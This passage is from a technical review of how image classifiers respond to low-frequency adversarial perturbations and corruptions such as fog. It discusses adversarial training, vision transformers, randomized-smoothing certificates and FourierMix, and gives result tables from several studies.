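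Bernhard and colleagues observed this adaptation directly. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on images containing only waves of up to about 6 cycles in each direction, placed the same filter in front of it, and attacked the filter and network together. The resulting perturbations were mostly at low frequencies. Adversarial perturbations are therefore spread evenly across frequencies for an ordinary network but not for every network, so a defence cannot rely on an even spread.

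Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) still recommend filtering. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, they write that it can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks. They attacked ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and then low-pass filtered the attacked images, which raised accuracy from 0% to around 40% at the best cut-off. But they computed the perturbations without the filter, so the 40% applies only to an attacker who does not know about it.

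### Low-frequency attacks on ImageNet defences

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether defences for ImageNet classifiers also work against low-frequency perturbations. They used the four best defences from a competition at NeurIPS 2017. Each defence put a preprocessing step, such as median smoothing or a trained denoiser, in front of several networks, and all four included the same adversarially trained network. They compared these defences with NASNet, a strong undefended classifier with ordinary training.

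The experiments confined perturbations to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number of cosine waves in each case. Low-frequency perturbations were the most effective. All four restrictions reduced the search space equally, so a smaller search space alone does not make an attack more efficient.

When the attack could use any frequency, it was much more effective against the undefended network than against the adversarially trained one. With low-frequency perturbations, this difference nearly disappeared, and the preprocessing steps added almost no protection. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences significantly reduced vulnerability only to perturbations outside the low frequencies.

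The "low" frequencies in these experiments include a lot of detail. The main comparison kept the lowest 128 of the 299 cosine frequencies in each direction, or 18% of all the waves. These extend to about 64 cycles across the picture, four times the highest frequency of a CIFAR-10 image.

The adversarially trained network used ensemble adversarial training (Tramèr and colleagues, 2017) rather than PGD training. This method trains a network partly on perturbations computed against other, fixed networks. The network's robustness was limited, since even an unrestricted attack succeeded consistently after ten steps. Its architecture also differed from NASNet's, so the defended and undefended networks differed in more than their training.

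The competition also allowed large perturbations, up to ε = 16/255. At this limit, people can see the low-frequency perturbations but still recognise what the picture shows. Sharma and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the ℓ∞ norm measures how visible a change is.

The attacks on CIFAR-10 targeted the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the attacks' success rates, in per cent, as the perturbations are limited to fewer frequency components. "Direct" perturbations were computed on the target network, and "transferred" ones on another adversarially trained network.

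| Cosine waves kept | Highest frequency in each direction | Direct | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (all) | 15.5 cycles | 54.6 | 38.1 |
| 576 | 11.5 cycles | 48.1 | 33.1 |
| 256 | 7.5 cycles | 46.4 | 28.8 |
| 64 | 3.5 cycles | 37.0 | 25.4 |
| 16 | 1.5 cycles | 26.5 | 20.0 |

On CIFAR-10, every frequency restriction weakened the attack, so the advantage of low-frequency perturbations did not appear. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the images. The narrowest low-frequency band in their ImageNet tests had 32 cosine frequencies in each direction, as many as a whole CIFAR-10 image has.

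The direct attack is a weak test of the difference between the datasets. Restricting the frequencies can speed up a short search, but it cannot improve on a search that already finds the worst case, because an unrestricted attacker can also choose low frequencies. On ImageNet too, the restriction did not strengthen a ten-step untargeted direct attack. The transferred perturbations are better evidence. Restricting them to low frequencies made them more effective against the defended ImageNet networks and less effective against the CIFAR-10 network.

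The table also shows that the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. The success rates appear to include the 12.9% of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Above this level, the full direct attack adds 41.7 percentage points, and the attack with only 64 waves (6% of the total) adds 24.1. There are no corresponding figures for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so this test doesn't show how much adversarial training reduced the vulnerability.

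### Gradients, attacks and missing frequencies on three datasets

Maiya and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. They limited perturbations to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other two. For ImageNet they used "free" adversarial training, which reduces computation by using the same gradients to update both the perturbation and the network's weights.

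They first measured how strongly the network responds to each frequency of a PGD perturbation. If $y_{\max}$ is the network's highest class score, $\delta$ the perturbation and $D$ the discrete cosine transform, they compute

$$D\left(\frac{\partial y_{\max}}{\partial\delta}\right)$$

and average it over the validation images. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had its largest values towards the high frequencies, and the adversarially trained one towards the low frequencies. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the largest values of the ordinary networks were already in the low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated them further. The pictures of these results use histogram equalisation, which stretches faint differences, so they show which frequencies matter more but not by how much.

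The second test attacked the networks at one frequency at a time and recorded the accuracy that remained. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks were more successful against the ordinary network, while low-frequency attacks were more successful against the adversarially trained one. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training improved robustness across the whole spectrum but left the pattern across frequencies much the same. The trends held when the researchers attacked wider frequency bands with a version of AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

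In the third experiment, Maiya and colleagues randomly deleted frequencies from the training images and tested the networks on complete images. They divided the spectrum into four bands and trained 36 networks per dataset, one for each combination of band and deletion rate. Deleting 90% of the frequencies in the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Very high deletion rates in the highest band had little or no effect on accuracy for TinyImageNet and ImageNet, but did affect it for CIFAR-10.

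The CIFAR-10 network lost only 2 points at a deletion rate of 90%, but each low frequency was still present about one time in ten, so the network had many chances to learn from it over a long training run. Removing low frequencies completely is far more harmful, as the band experiment in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* showed.

The larger losses on the other datasets may partly reflect harder tasks with more classes. But difficulty cannot fully explain them, because a harder task should also make a network depend more on fine detail, and deleting the highest band hurt performance only on CIFAR-10.

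Image size complicates the comparison further. Maiya and colleagues number the frequencies from 0 to 63 in the order that JPEG compression uses for blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The lowest band, 0 to 15, extends to about half of the highest frequency along a row, which is 8 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image, 16 across a TinyImageNet image and 56 across an ImageNet image. The lowest band on ImageNet therefore includes structure much too fine for a CIFAR-10 image to contain, and losing it should do more harm.

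To test whether image size mattered, the researchers shrank the TinyImageNet and ImageNet images, trained new networks on them and measured the gradients again. They report similar behaviour at the smaller sizes and attribute the difference from CIFAR-10 to the content of the datasets. They did not repeat the deletion experiment on the smaller images, so image size may still account for part of the gap between 2 and 35 points.

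### Whether the shift to low frequencies is a CIFAR-10 result

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) had claimed, in *Towards Frequency-based Explanation for Robust CNN*, that adversarial training shifts a network's attention from high to low frequencies. Their measure was the occlusion score, the change in a class score when one frequency is missing from the image:

$$O_f(x)=\left|h(x)^c-h(x_{\hat f})^c\right|.$$

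Here $h(x)^c$ is the score for class $c$, and $x_{\hat f}$ is the image without frequency $f$. This comes closer to measuring reliance than an attack does.

Maiya and colleagues object that the claim rests on CIFAR-10 alone. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, they found that the score was already higher at low frequencies after ordinary training, and that adversarial training changed it at all frequencies. They conclude that the claim of a shift from high to low frequencies is "not entirely true".

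The objection is right about ordinary networks, and it agrees with the margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured. A general account of adversarial training therefore cannot rest on the assumption that these networks depend mainly on high frequencies.

It is less convincing as an argument that no shift takes place. Maiya and colleagues measured gradients and found that adversarial training concentrated the response further in the low and middle frequencies on both TinyImageNet and ImageNet. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* reports the same shift in gradients on ImageNet, from middle frequencies to low ones.

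*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the spectra of 20-step PGD perturbations, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of the standard network had more high-frequency energy than those of the adversarially trained one. The standard ImageNet network, a vision transformer, showed less of this high-frequency emphasis but still had a stronger response at middle frequencies than its adversarially trained counterpart. The paper scales each spectrum to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison shows only differences in shape, not whether a network became more or less vulnerable at a given frequency.

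These results suggest that adversarial training shifts vulnerability towards lower frequencies on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The reversal is complete on CIFAR-10, while on ImageNet the shift is smaller and starts from the middle of the spectrum.

In the same 2026 work, the perturbation spectrum was a poor guide to robustness for a linear classifier trained on the internal features of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations of this classifier had little high-frequency energy, much like those of an adversarially trained network. The classifier withstood small perturbations better than a standard network, but still needed adversarial training to be competitive at the usual perturbation budget.

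### Conflicting results on low-frequency robustness

Maiya and colleagues report that adversarial training makes ImageNet networks more robust at every frequency, while Sharma and colleagues found hardly any benefit at low frequencies. The results conflict, since both groups attacked ImageNet classifiers with perturbations confined to part of the spectrum, but their experiments differ in several other respects.

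Maiya and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 networks at a budget of 4/255, while Sharma and colleagues compared two different architectures at 16/255. A network that withstands low-frequency changes of 4/255 may well fail at four times that size. Maiya and colleagues also report that people cannot see low-frequency perturbations on the larger datasets, which is plausible at 4/255 and does not contradict the visible changes at 16/255.

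The training methods are probably the most important difference. PGD training and its "free" version compute new perturbations against the current network throughout training. As the network becomes more robust to high frequencies, the most harmful perturbations shift to lower frequencies, and the network then trains on those as well. In ensemble adversarial training, some perturbations come from fixed networks, so they do not shift as the defended network changes. The defended network may therefore have trained on too few harmful low-frequency perturbations.

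Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the weakness comes from such a gap in training or whether robustness at low frequencies is intrinsically difficult. The later results suggest a gap in training, particularly as Maiya and colleagues also obtained low-frequency robustness by training on low-frequency perturbations alone. This is still an inference, because neither group varied the training method while keeping the architecture, budget and attack the same. Until someone does, it is safest to read the 2019 result as a finding about the 2017 competition defences, not about PGD training on ImageNet.

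A classifier can be more robust to small low-frequency attacks and still have the very low accuracy in fog that Rusak and colleagues measured on ImageNet, because fog changes an image far more than a budget of 4/255 allows.

### One training penalty with different results

Bernhard and colleagues approached the role of the dataset from the other direction. They pushed networks towards particular frequencies during training and then measured their robustness. Let $f(x)$ be the network's class scores for an image, and $x_{\text{low}}$ and $x_{\text{high}}$ its low-pass and high-pass filtered versions. The training loss was

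$$L(x,y)+\lambda_1\lVert f(x)-f(x_{\text{low}})\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert f(x)-f(x_{\text{high}})\rVert^2,$$

where $L$ is the usual classification loss. The $\lambda_1$ term penalises the network if its scores change when the image loses its fine detail. The $\lambda_2$ term does the same for the loss of broad shading. None of this training involved adversarial examples.

The datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN (photos of house numbers), and "Small ImageNet", which has ten broad classes of ImageNet images at 224 by 224 pixels. The table gives the best accuracy in per cent under a PGD attack with ε = 0.03, slightly less than 8/255.

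| Penalty | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency term only | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Both terms | 30 | 12 | 36 |

The low-frequency term alone made the SVHN network fairly robust but had no effect on the other two. On SVHN, accuracy under attack depended on the cut-off. It was 41% when the filtered images kept waves up to about 6 cycles, and 0% when they kept waves up to about 10.

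Bernhard and colleagues explain the difference by which frequencies carry useful information in each dataset. An ordinary SVHN network remains accurate on strongly blurred images and is insensitive to high-frequency waves. On CIFAR-10, useful information extends across the spectrum, and an ordinary network is sensitive to high-frequency waves too. The penalty encourages the network to use low frequencies but does not stop it from also using fragile high-frequency patterns. They tested this explanation by applying the penalty to a version of CIFAR-10 without high frequencies. Accuracy under attack reached 11%, which gives the explanation some support, although the network still misclassified most attacked images.

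Small ImageNet fits this pattern less well. The low-frequency term alone gave no robustness there, whereas both terms together gave 36%. The low-frequency term does help on SVHN, and Maiya and colleagues found that ordinary ImageNet networks already lean towards low frequencies, so this lean is evidently not enough to predict whether the penalty will work. The Small ImageNet network also had a different architecture, MobileNetV2, and Bernhard and colleagues tried fewer cut-offs on it because each training run took a lot of computation.

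The penalty's effect also changed when it was combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone gave 84% clean accuracy and 55% under attack. Adding only the high-frequency term raised accuracy under attack to 60% at the best cut-offs and barely changed clean accuracy. On SVHN, adding both terms raised accuracy under attack from 54% to 66% and lowered clean accuracy from 93% to 92%. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that adversarial training already biases the model towards low frequencies, so a term for high frequencies adds more.

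They also tested how well perturbations transfer between networks. Perturbations computed on a network that sees only high frequencies became less effective against an ordinary network as the filter removed more low frequencies. They concluded that purely high-frequency perturbations are inefficient. On CIFAR-10, this seems to contradict Maiya and colleagues, whose high-frequency attacks on an ordinary network were more successful than their low-frequency ones. Maiya and colleagues' direct attacks are stronger evidence about the ordinary network, because a perturbation computed on another network can fail to transfer when the two networks use different patterns, even if both are vulnerable at the same frequencies.

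### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Maiya and colleagues compared the datasets mostly with one architecture. They repeated the gradient measurement with VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and found the same trends on all three datasets. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, may behave differently.

Chen and colleagues compared four ordinary convolutional networks with three vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and repeated the tests on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They attacked each network at ε = 8/255 and then applied the same low-pass filter to the adversarial images and the originals. If accuracy differs between the two sets only when the filter lets high frequencies through, the high-frequency part of the perturbation must be causing the difference.

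For the convolutional networks, there was almost no gap when only low frequencies remained, but one appeared as the middle and high frequencies were added back. For the transformers, there was a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points even at low frequencies, and it grew rapidly as higher frequencies were added back. Three other attacks gave similar results. Chen and colleagues conclude that perturbations work mainly through middle and high frequencies on convolutional networks, and through low and middle frequencies on transformers.

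Input size could account for part of this difference. One of the transformers, ViT-B/16, normally takes 224-by-224-pixel images. If the researchers enlarged the 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 images to fit, all the original detail would lie in the lowest seventh of the new frequency range, and the transformer would probably respond little to higher frequencies.

Other measurements disagree about which frequencies transformers are typically sensitive to. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* found that an ImageNet transformer was more sensitive to middle and high frequencies, and the standard transformer in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* stood out at middle frequencies. These studies used different datasets and measures, so the claim that transformers are vulnerable at low frequencies has not yet been established beyond the small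 images on which Chen and colleagues tested it.

The only adversarially trained networks that Chen and colleagues tested were convolutional. They combined the low frequencies of an adversarial image with the high frequencies of the original, and vice versa, moving the cutoff between them in steps. The middle and high frequencies of the perturbation caused most of the errors on a standard ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of them on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. This agrees with the reversal that Maiya and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Because the attacks were not restricted by frequency, the result also avoids the leakage that the sign step causes when an attack targets one frequency.

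Perturbations made against the adversarially trained network still had some high-frequency energy. When Chen and colleagues divided the spectrum of the adversarial images by that of the originals, the ratio was above one at high frequencies, though by less than for the standard network. Photographs have so little energy at those frequencies that even a weak perturbation there raises the ratio noticeably. Still, the energy of the perturbations must fall off less steeply with frequency than that of the photographs, so the resemblance that Yin and colleagues describe is only approximate.

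## Certified classifiers under low-frequency corruptions

A harmful perturbation may exist even when an attack fails to find one. Certified classifiers address this by giving each prediction a radius within which no change to the image can alter that prediction. The usual method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which relies on training with Gaussian noise. This training makes ordinary classifiers worse on foggy and low-contrast images, so one would expect certified classifiers to share the weakness.

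### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a smoothed classifier $g$ from any base classifier $f$. To classify an image, they make many copies, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, run $f$ on all of them and take the most frequent answer. Suppose $f$ gives the most frequent answer with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. The answer of $g$ then stays the same for every change to the image with a Euclidean length below

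$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

For example, if σ = 0.25 and $f$ labels 90% of the noisy copies "truck" and the other 10% "ship", the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.

With only two classes, the formula reduces to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This is Ford and colleagues' expression for the distance from a picture to the nearest error of a linear classifier, and the proof shows why it reappears. Among all base classifiers that label 90% of the copies "truck", the one that a given change $\delta$ harms most is linear, with its boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For this worst case, the share of "truck" answers after the change is

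$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of length 0.2 lowers the share from 90% to 68%, and one of length 0.32 lowers it to 50%, so the majority is lost. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no guarantee for any change longer than $R$ follows from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. Length does not depend on frequency, so the certified region is a ball that extends equally far in every wave's direction.

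Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most frequent answer and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, with 99.9% confidence. Even if all the copies agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. The procedure treats all remaining answers as belonging to a single rival class, so it abstains unless the lower bound is above one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that estimating $p_B$ separately can give a positive radius even when that bound is below one half.

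The base classifier has to work on noisy images, but *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that classifiers are not inherently robust to such noise. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier with Gaussian augmentation at the same σ they use for smoothing.

The noise added at test time gives a smoothed classifier a second reason to depend on low frequencies. With σ = 0.25, the noise in each wave of a CIFAR-10 image typically has an L2 norm of about 0.6 over the three colour channels. The image's own waves typically have a norm of 3.5 at one cycle but only 0.35 at ten cycles. The majority vote reduces random errors, but noise still hides much of the fine detail in every copy the base classifier receives.

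The vote itself also does not protect against a low-frequency shift. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear classifier with two classes does not change any of its predictions. The noise-trained classifier in the two-frequency model therefore makes the same predictions after smoothing, and its accuracy still falls to 50% when the low frequency shifts by 10.

### Certified radii on corrupted images

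*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra et al., 2021) measured these radii on corrupted images. It used a ResNet-110 with σ = 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 for ImageNet. The test images came from CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, and from a newer companion dataset for each, which has ten other corruptions.

Their measure is the average certified radius (ACR), which counts every wrong answer as a radius of zero. They divided the fifteen standard corruptions into three groups by the appearance of their spectra. The high-frequency group contains noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, the middle group contains blur and elastic distortion, and the low-frequency group contains fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast. The table gives the ACR of the classifiers trained with Gaussian augmentation, averaged over the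 five severities.

| Test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.238 | 0.600 |
| High-frequency group | 0.435 | 0.208 | 0.385 |
| Middle group | 0.353 | 0.182 | 0.228 |
| Low-frequency group | 0.301 | 0.131 | 0.155 |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.207 | 0.419 |
| Snow | 0.394 | 0.177 | 0.148 |
| Frost | 0.347 | 0.153 | 0.170 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.013 |
| Contrast | 0.137 | 0.051 | 0.027 |

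Sun, Mehra and colleagues report that low-frequency corruptions lower the ACR by 35% to 75%. In the table, the ACR on the low-frequency group is below the clean value by 35% on CIFAR-10, 45% on CIFAR-100 and 74% on ImageNet. Fog alone lowers it by 59% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on ImageNet.

Fog and contrast account for most of the difference between the low-frequency and middle groups. Without them, the low-frequency group would lose only 15% on CIFAR-10, less than the middle group's 23%, and the two groups would lose about the same amount on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Frost, which Sun, Mehra and colleagues name alongside fog as an example of the weakness, reduces the ACR on CIFAR-10 no more than motion blur does. As with uncertified classifiers, "low-frequency" describes the weakness too broadly.

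Training for larger radii does not remove the problem. On CIFAR-10, Sun, Mehra and colleagues also tested SmoothAdv, which trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, and MACER, which adds a term that rewards a larger radius. Both raise the ACR on clean images and on every corruption, but the ACR still falls by 36% to 37% on the low-frequency group.

To check that the result does not depend on one benchmark, they drew Fourier heat maps for the three CIFAR-10 classifiers, plotting the ACR instead of the error rate. They added waves of norm 4, as Yin and colleagues did. For all three classifiers, the ACR stayed below 0.3 at low to middle frequencies and was much higher near the edges of the map. This weak area includes middle frequencies, whereas Yin and colleagues' map of a noise-trained network showed weakness only at the lowest frequencies. The two maps measure different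 things, since a wave can shrink the certified radius without changing the predicted class.

### Whether accuracy or the radius falls

A lower ACR can mean more wrong answers, smaller radii around the right ones, or both. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports accuracy and ACR separately on CIFAR-10-C. For a classifier trained with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25, accuracy falls from 76.6% on clean images to 52.4% in fog and 39.4% at low contrast. The ACR falls from 0.424 on clean images to 0.197 in fog and 0.146 at low contrast. Dividing the ACR by the accuracy gives the average radius around a correct answer, which is 0.55 on clean images, 0.38 in fog and 0.37 at low contrast. Accuracy and this average radius both fall under each corruption, and in fog each falls by about a third.

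These figures come from only 100 images per corruption and severity, and the accuracy counts an abstention as an error. In fog, the correct class may often be the most frequent answer but still be the answer for fewer than half of the copies, so the smoothed classifier is probably right more than 52.4% of the time.

The ACR is a problematic measure because it depends far more on easy images than on hard ones, as *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao et al., 2024) shows. This happens because the radius changes very quickly when $p_A$ is close to 1. At σ = 0.25, a fall in $p_A$ from 0.999 to 0.99 shrinks the radius from 0.77 to 0.58. This 25% loss is as large as the loss from frost on CIFAR-10, though the smoothed classifier still makes the same prediction.

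A measure that counts images instead of averaging radii is therefore useful. *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, the published version of Sun, Mehra and colleagues' work, reports the share of images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.25. For the ResNet-110 with Gaussian augmentation, this share is 65.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 61.9% on the high-frequency group, 53.7% on the middle group and 44.6% on the low-frequency group. The order is the same as for the ACR, so the pattern is not due to the choice of metric.

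The same test included a ResNet-18 certified with CROWN-IBP, which computes bounds on a network's output over all permitted inputs and needs no random noise. Its share fell from 39.1% on clean images to 24.9% on the low-frequency group, a relative loss of 36%, compared with 34% for a smoothed ResNet-18. The weakness can therefore occur without noise at test time. It more likely comes from training for robustness to small changes, whichever method provides the proof.

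Sun, Mehra and colleagues argue that the corruptions are not simply too hard, because leading uncertified robust networks stay accurate on all three groups. This comparison is loose because it sets one kind of classifier's accuracy against another's certified radius. But comparing accuracy alone also suggests that smoothed classifiers have a special weakness. The smoothed classifier in the 2022 measurements keeps 68% of its clean accuracy in fog, while Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network keeps 77% and their naturally trained one keeps 93%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the networks and noise levels differ.

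### Why a valid certificate does not help in fog

These results are consistent with the theorem, because a certificate covers a ball around the image that the classifier receives. If that image is a foggy truck and 90% of its noisy copies are classified as "ship", the classifier labels it "ship" with a certified radius of 0.32, and every image within 0.32 of the foggy one also gets the label "ship". The certificate guarantees that the label is stable, whether or not it is correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, and Sun, Mao and colleagues prove that its ACR can grow without limit as the number of noisy copies increases.

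Researchers know the true labels in a benchmark, so they can set the radius of a wrong answer to zero. In practice, a user sees only the answer and its radius.

The certificate of the clear image does not cover the foggy image either. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes the guarantees of smoothing as covering additive perturbations. Fog can be written as one, the difference between the foggy image and the clear one, but this difference is far too long for the certificate to cover. By Kireev and colleagues' measurements, the most severe fog on CIFAR-10-C is on average more than ten times as long as the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify at σ = 0.25, and even the mildest contrast change is about three times as long.

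More noise increases the largest radius that can be certified but obscures too much of the image. At σ = 1 the limit rises to about 3.8, which would be enough for the mildest contrast change. But *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Gaussian augmentation at this noise level classifies only 47.1% of clean images correctly, and only 2.7% correctly with a certified radius of at least 2.5.

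One alternative is to certify against the transformation itself. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to semantic transformations such as blur by adding noise to the transformation rather than only to the pixels. A certificate can then cover a large change in the pixels if it results from a small change in the transformation's setting. *GSmooth* also improved accuracy on most of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions tested. But this approach requires knowing the transformation in advance, while Sun, Mehra and colleagues are interested in corruptions that nobody anticipated.

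### FourierMix

Sun, Mehra and colleagues trace the weakness to the flat spectrum of Gaussian noise. Their remedy, FourierMix, changes every frequency in proportion to its strength. It takes the Fourier transform of a training image and alters the amplitude $A$ and phase $P$ of each wave:

$$A'(u,v)=A(u,v)\cdot a,\qquad P'(u,v)=P(u,v)+b.$$

The factor $a$ is uniform between $1-s_A$ and $1+s_A$, with $s_A$ from 0.2 to 0.6. The shift $b$ comes from a Gaussian cut off at $\pm s_P$, with $s_P$ between 15 and 45 degrees for CIFAR images. The Gaussian is so wide that $b$ is nearly uniform between the cut-offs. With $s_A$ = 0.4, the amplitude of a one-cycle wave can change by up to 1.4 if it starts at 3.5, and that of a ten-cycle wave by up to 0.14 if it starts at 0.35. Gaussian noise disturbs both waves equally. The method then blends the result with a geometrically distorted copy and with the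 original image.

A second component, hierarchical consistency regularization (HCR), penalises differences between the network's outputs for versions of the same image. At each training step, the network receives the original image and two FourierMix versions of it, each with two different samples of Gaussian noise. One term of the penalty reduces differences between the outputs for the two noisy copies of each of these three images, and another reduces differences between the three images' average outputs.

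The next table shows the ACR with each component. The consistency term in the second row applies only to noisy copies of the original image.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | High | Middle | Low | ImageNet, clean | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |
| Noise and consistency | 0.535 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.346 | 0.736 | 0.581 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
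| Noise and FourierMix | 0.455 | 0.453 | 0.386 | 0.326 | – | – | – | – |
| Noise, FourierMix and HCR | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 | 0.750 | 0.567 | 0.387 | 0.239 |

The full method, which combines consistency with FourierMix, improves on plain Gaussian augmentation in every column. On CIFAR-10, consistency alone raises the ACR everywhere but leaves the relative loss on the low-frequency group at 35%. FourierMix alone hardly changes the overall ACR but reduces that loss to 28%, the same as the full method. The published paper's claim that FourierMix "helps eliminate the spectral bias" is therefore too strong. On ImageNet, the full method still loses 68% on the low-frequency group, and its ACR is 0.039 in fog, compared with 0.750 on clean images.

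The reductions in certified radius are small. FourierMix alone lowers the clean ACR on CIFAR-10 from 0.461 to 0.455, and on ImageNet the full method does slightly worse on high-frequency corruptions than consistency alone. Training takes more compute because each step uses six noisy images for every original. The weights of the two consistency terms also need different settings for each dataset.

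Sun, Mehra and colleagues built CIFAR-10-F and CIFAR-100-F to test classifiers across the whole spectrum. Each consists of 192 test sets, with noise centred on one of 16 frequencies at one of four degrees of spread and three strengths. The strengths are norms of 8, 10 and 12, so at a given strength the noise has the same norm at every frequency. FourierMix with HCR had the most even results across the spectrum. When the noise was concentrated around one frequency, the classifiers' ACR dipped most in the middle of the range, which again suggests that they are not weakest at the very lowest frequencies.

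Adapting the classifier to the corruption at test time did not help. Sun, Mehra and colleagues adjusted the normalisation layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 500 images of each corruption before certifying it, and the average ACR on CIFAR-10-C fell from 0.363 to 0.356.

### Later results on corrupted images

A classifier's ACR in fog can rise without its accuracy improving. CAT-RS, the training method in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, treats images differently according to how often the classifier labels their noisy copies correctly. Compared with Gaussian augmentation, it raised the ACR from 0.197 to 0.293 in fog and from 0.146 to 0.228 at low contrast. Accuracy went from 52.4% to 51.4% in fog and from 39.4% to 37.8% at low contrast, but the sample is too small for these differences to be meaningful. The ACR gain came entirely from larger radii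 around answers that were already correct. On most other corruptions CAT-RS also improved accuracy, and average accuracy over all fifteen rose from 64.4% to 70.1%.

Sun, Mao and colleagues find the same tendency on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. All the specialised training methods they tested, including consistency regularization, raised the ACR but did worse than plain Gaussian augmentation on images where $p_A$ is small. This casts some doubt on FourierMix too, since it relies on a consistency penalty. With FourierMix, the share of low-frequency images classified correctly with a radius of at least 0.25 rose from 44.6% to 52.2%. But at σ = 0.25, the classifier must label at least 84% of an image's noisy copies correctly to reach that radius, so part of this gain may also come from images that it already got right.

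*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, examined networks with deterministic ℓ∞ certificates. On MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, certified training improved on standard training for every corruption except brightness, where adversarial training also failed. Certified training also did better than standard training on CIFAR-10-C. However, *CTBENCH* reported the ratio of accuracy on corrupted images to accuracy on clean ones, which favours weak classifiers. At ε = 8/255, the certified CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48% to 54% of clean images correctly, compared with 91% for a standard network. A standard network that kept 60% of its accuracy under a corruption would therefore classify about as many corrupted images correctly as the best certified network would if it lost no accuracy.

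## Training that targets low-frequency changes

If fog and loss of contrast cause damage at low frequencies, an obvious remedy is to add low-frequency changes to the training images. FourierMix, which alters each wave in proportion to its strength, reduced but did not eliminate the weakness of certified classifiers. Other groups have tried random noise, adversarial perturbations and image transformations. The results depend heavily on whether the test uses the same kind of change as the training.

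### Noise with the spectrum of fog

Yin and colleagues measured how strongly the fog corruption changes each wave in CIFAR-10 images, then built random noise of the same strength. Their "fog noise" is

$$\sum_{i,j} z_{i,j}\,U_{i,j},\qquad z_{i,j}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2),$$

where $U_{i,j}$ is the unit-length wave used in the Fourier heat map and $\sigma_{i,j}$ matches the typical size of fog's change to that wave. They trained a network on images with this noise and tested it on the fog corruption. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

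| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

Training on fog noise lowered accuracy at every fog level, by 5 points in the mildest fog and 28 in the densest. Lower clean accuracy can explain only a small part of the drop. The network still classified 90.9% of the mildly foggy images correctly, so it presumably does at least as well on clear ones, where the natural network scores about 96%. The heat map showed fewer errors at low frequencies, so the training did have an effect there.

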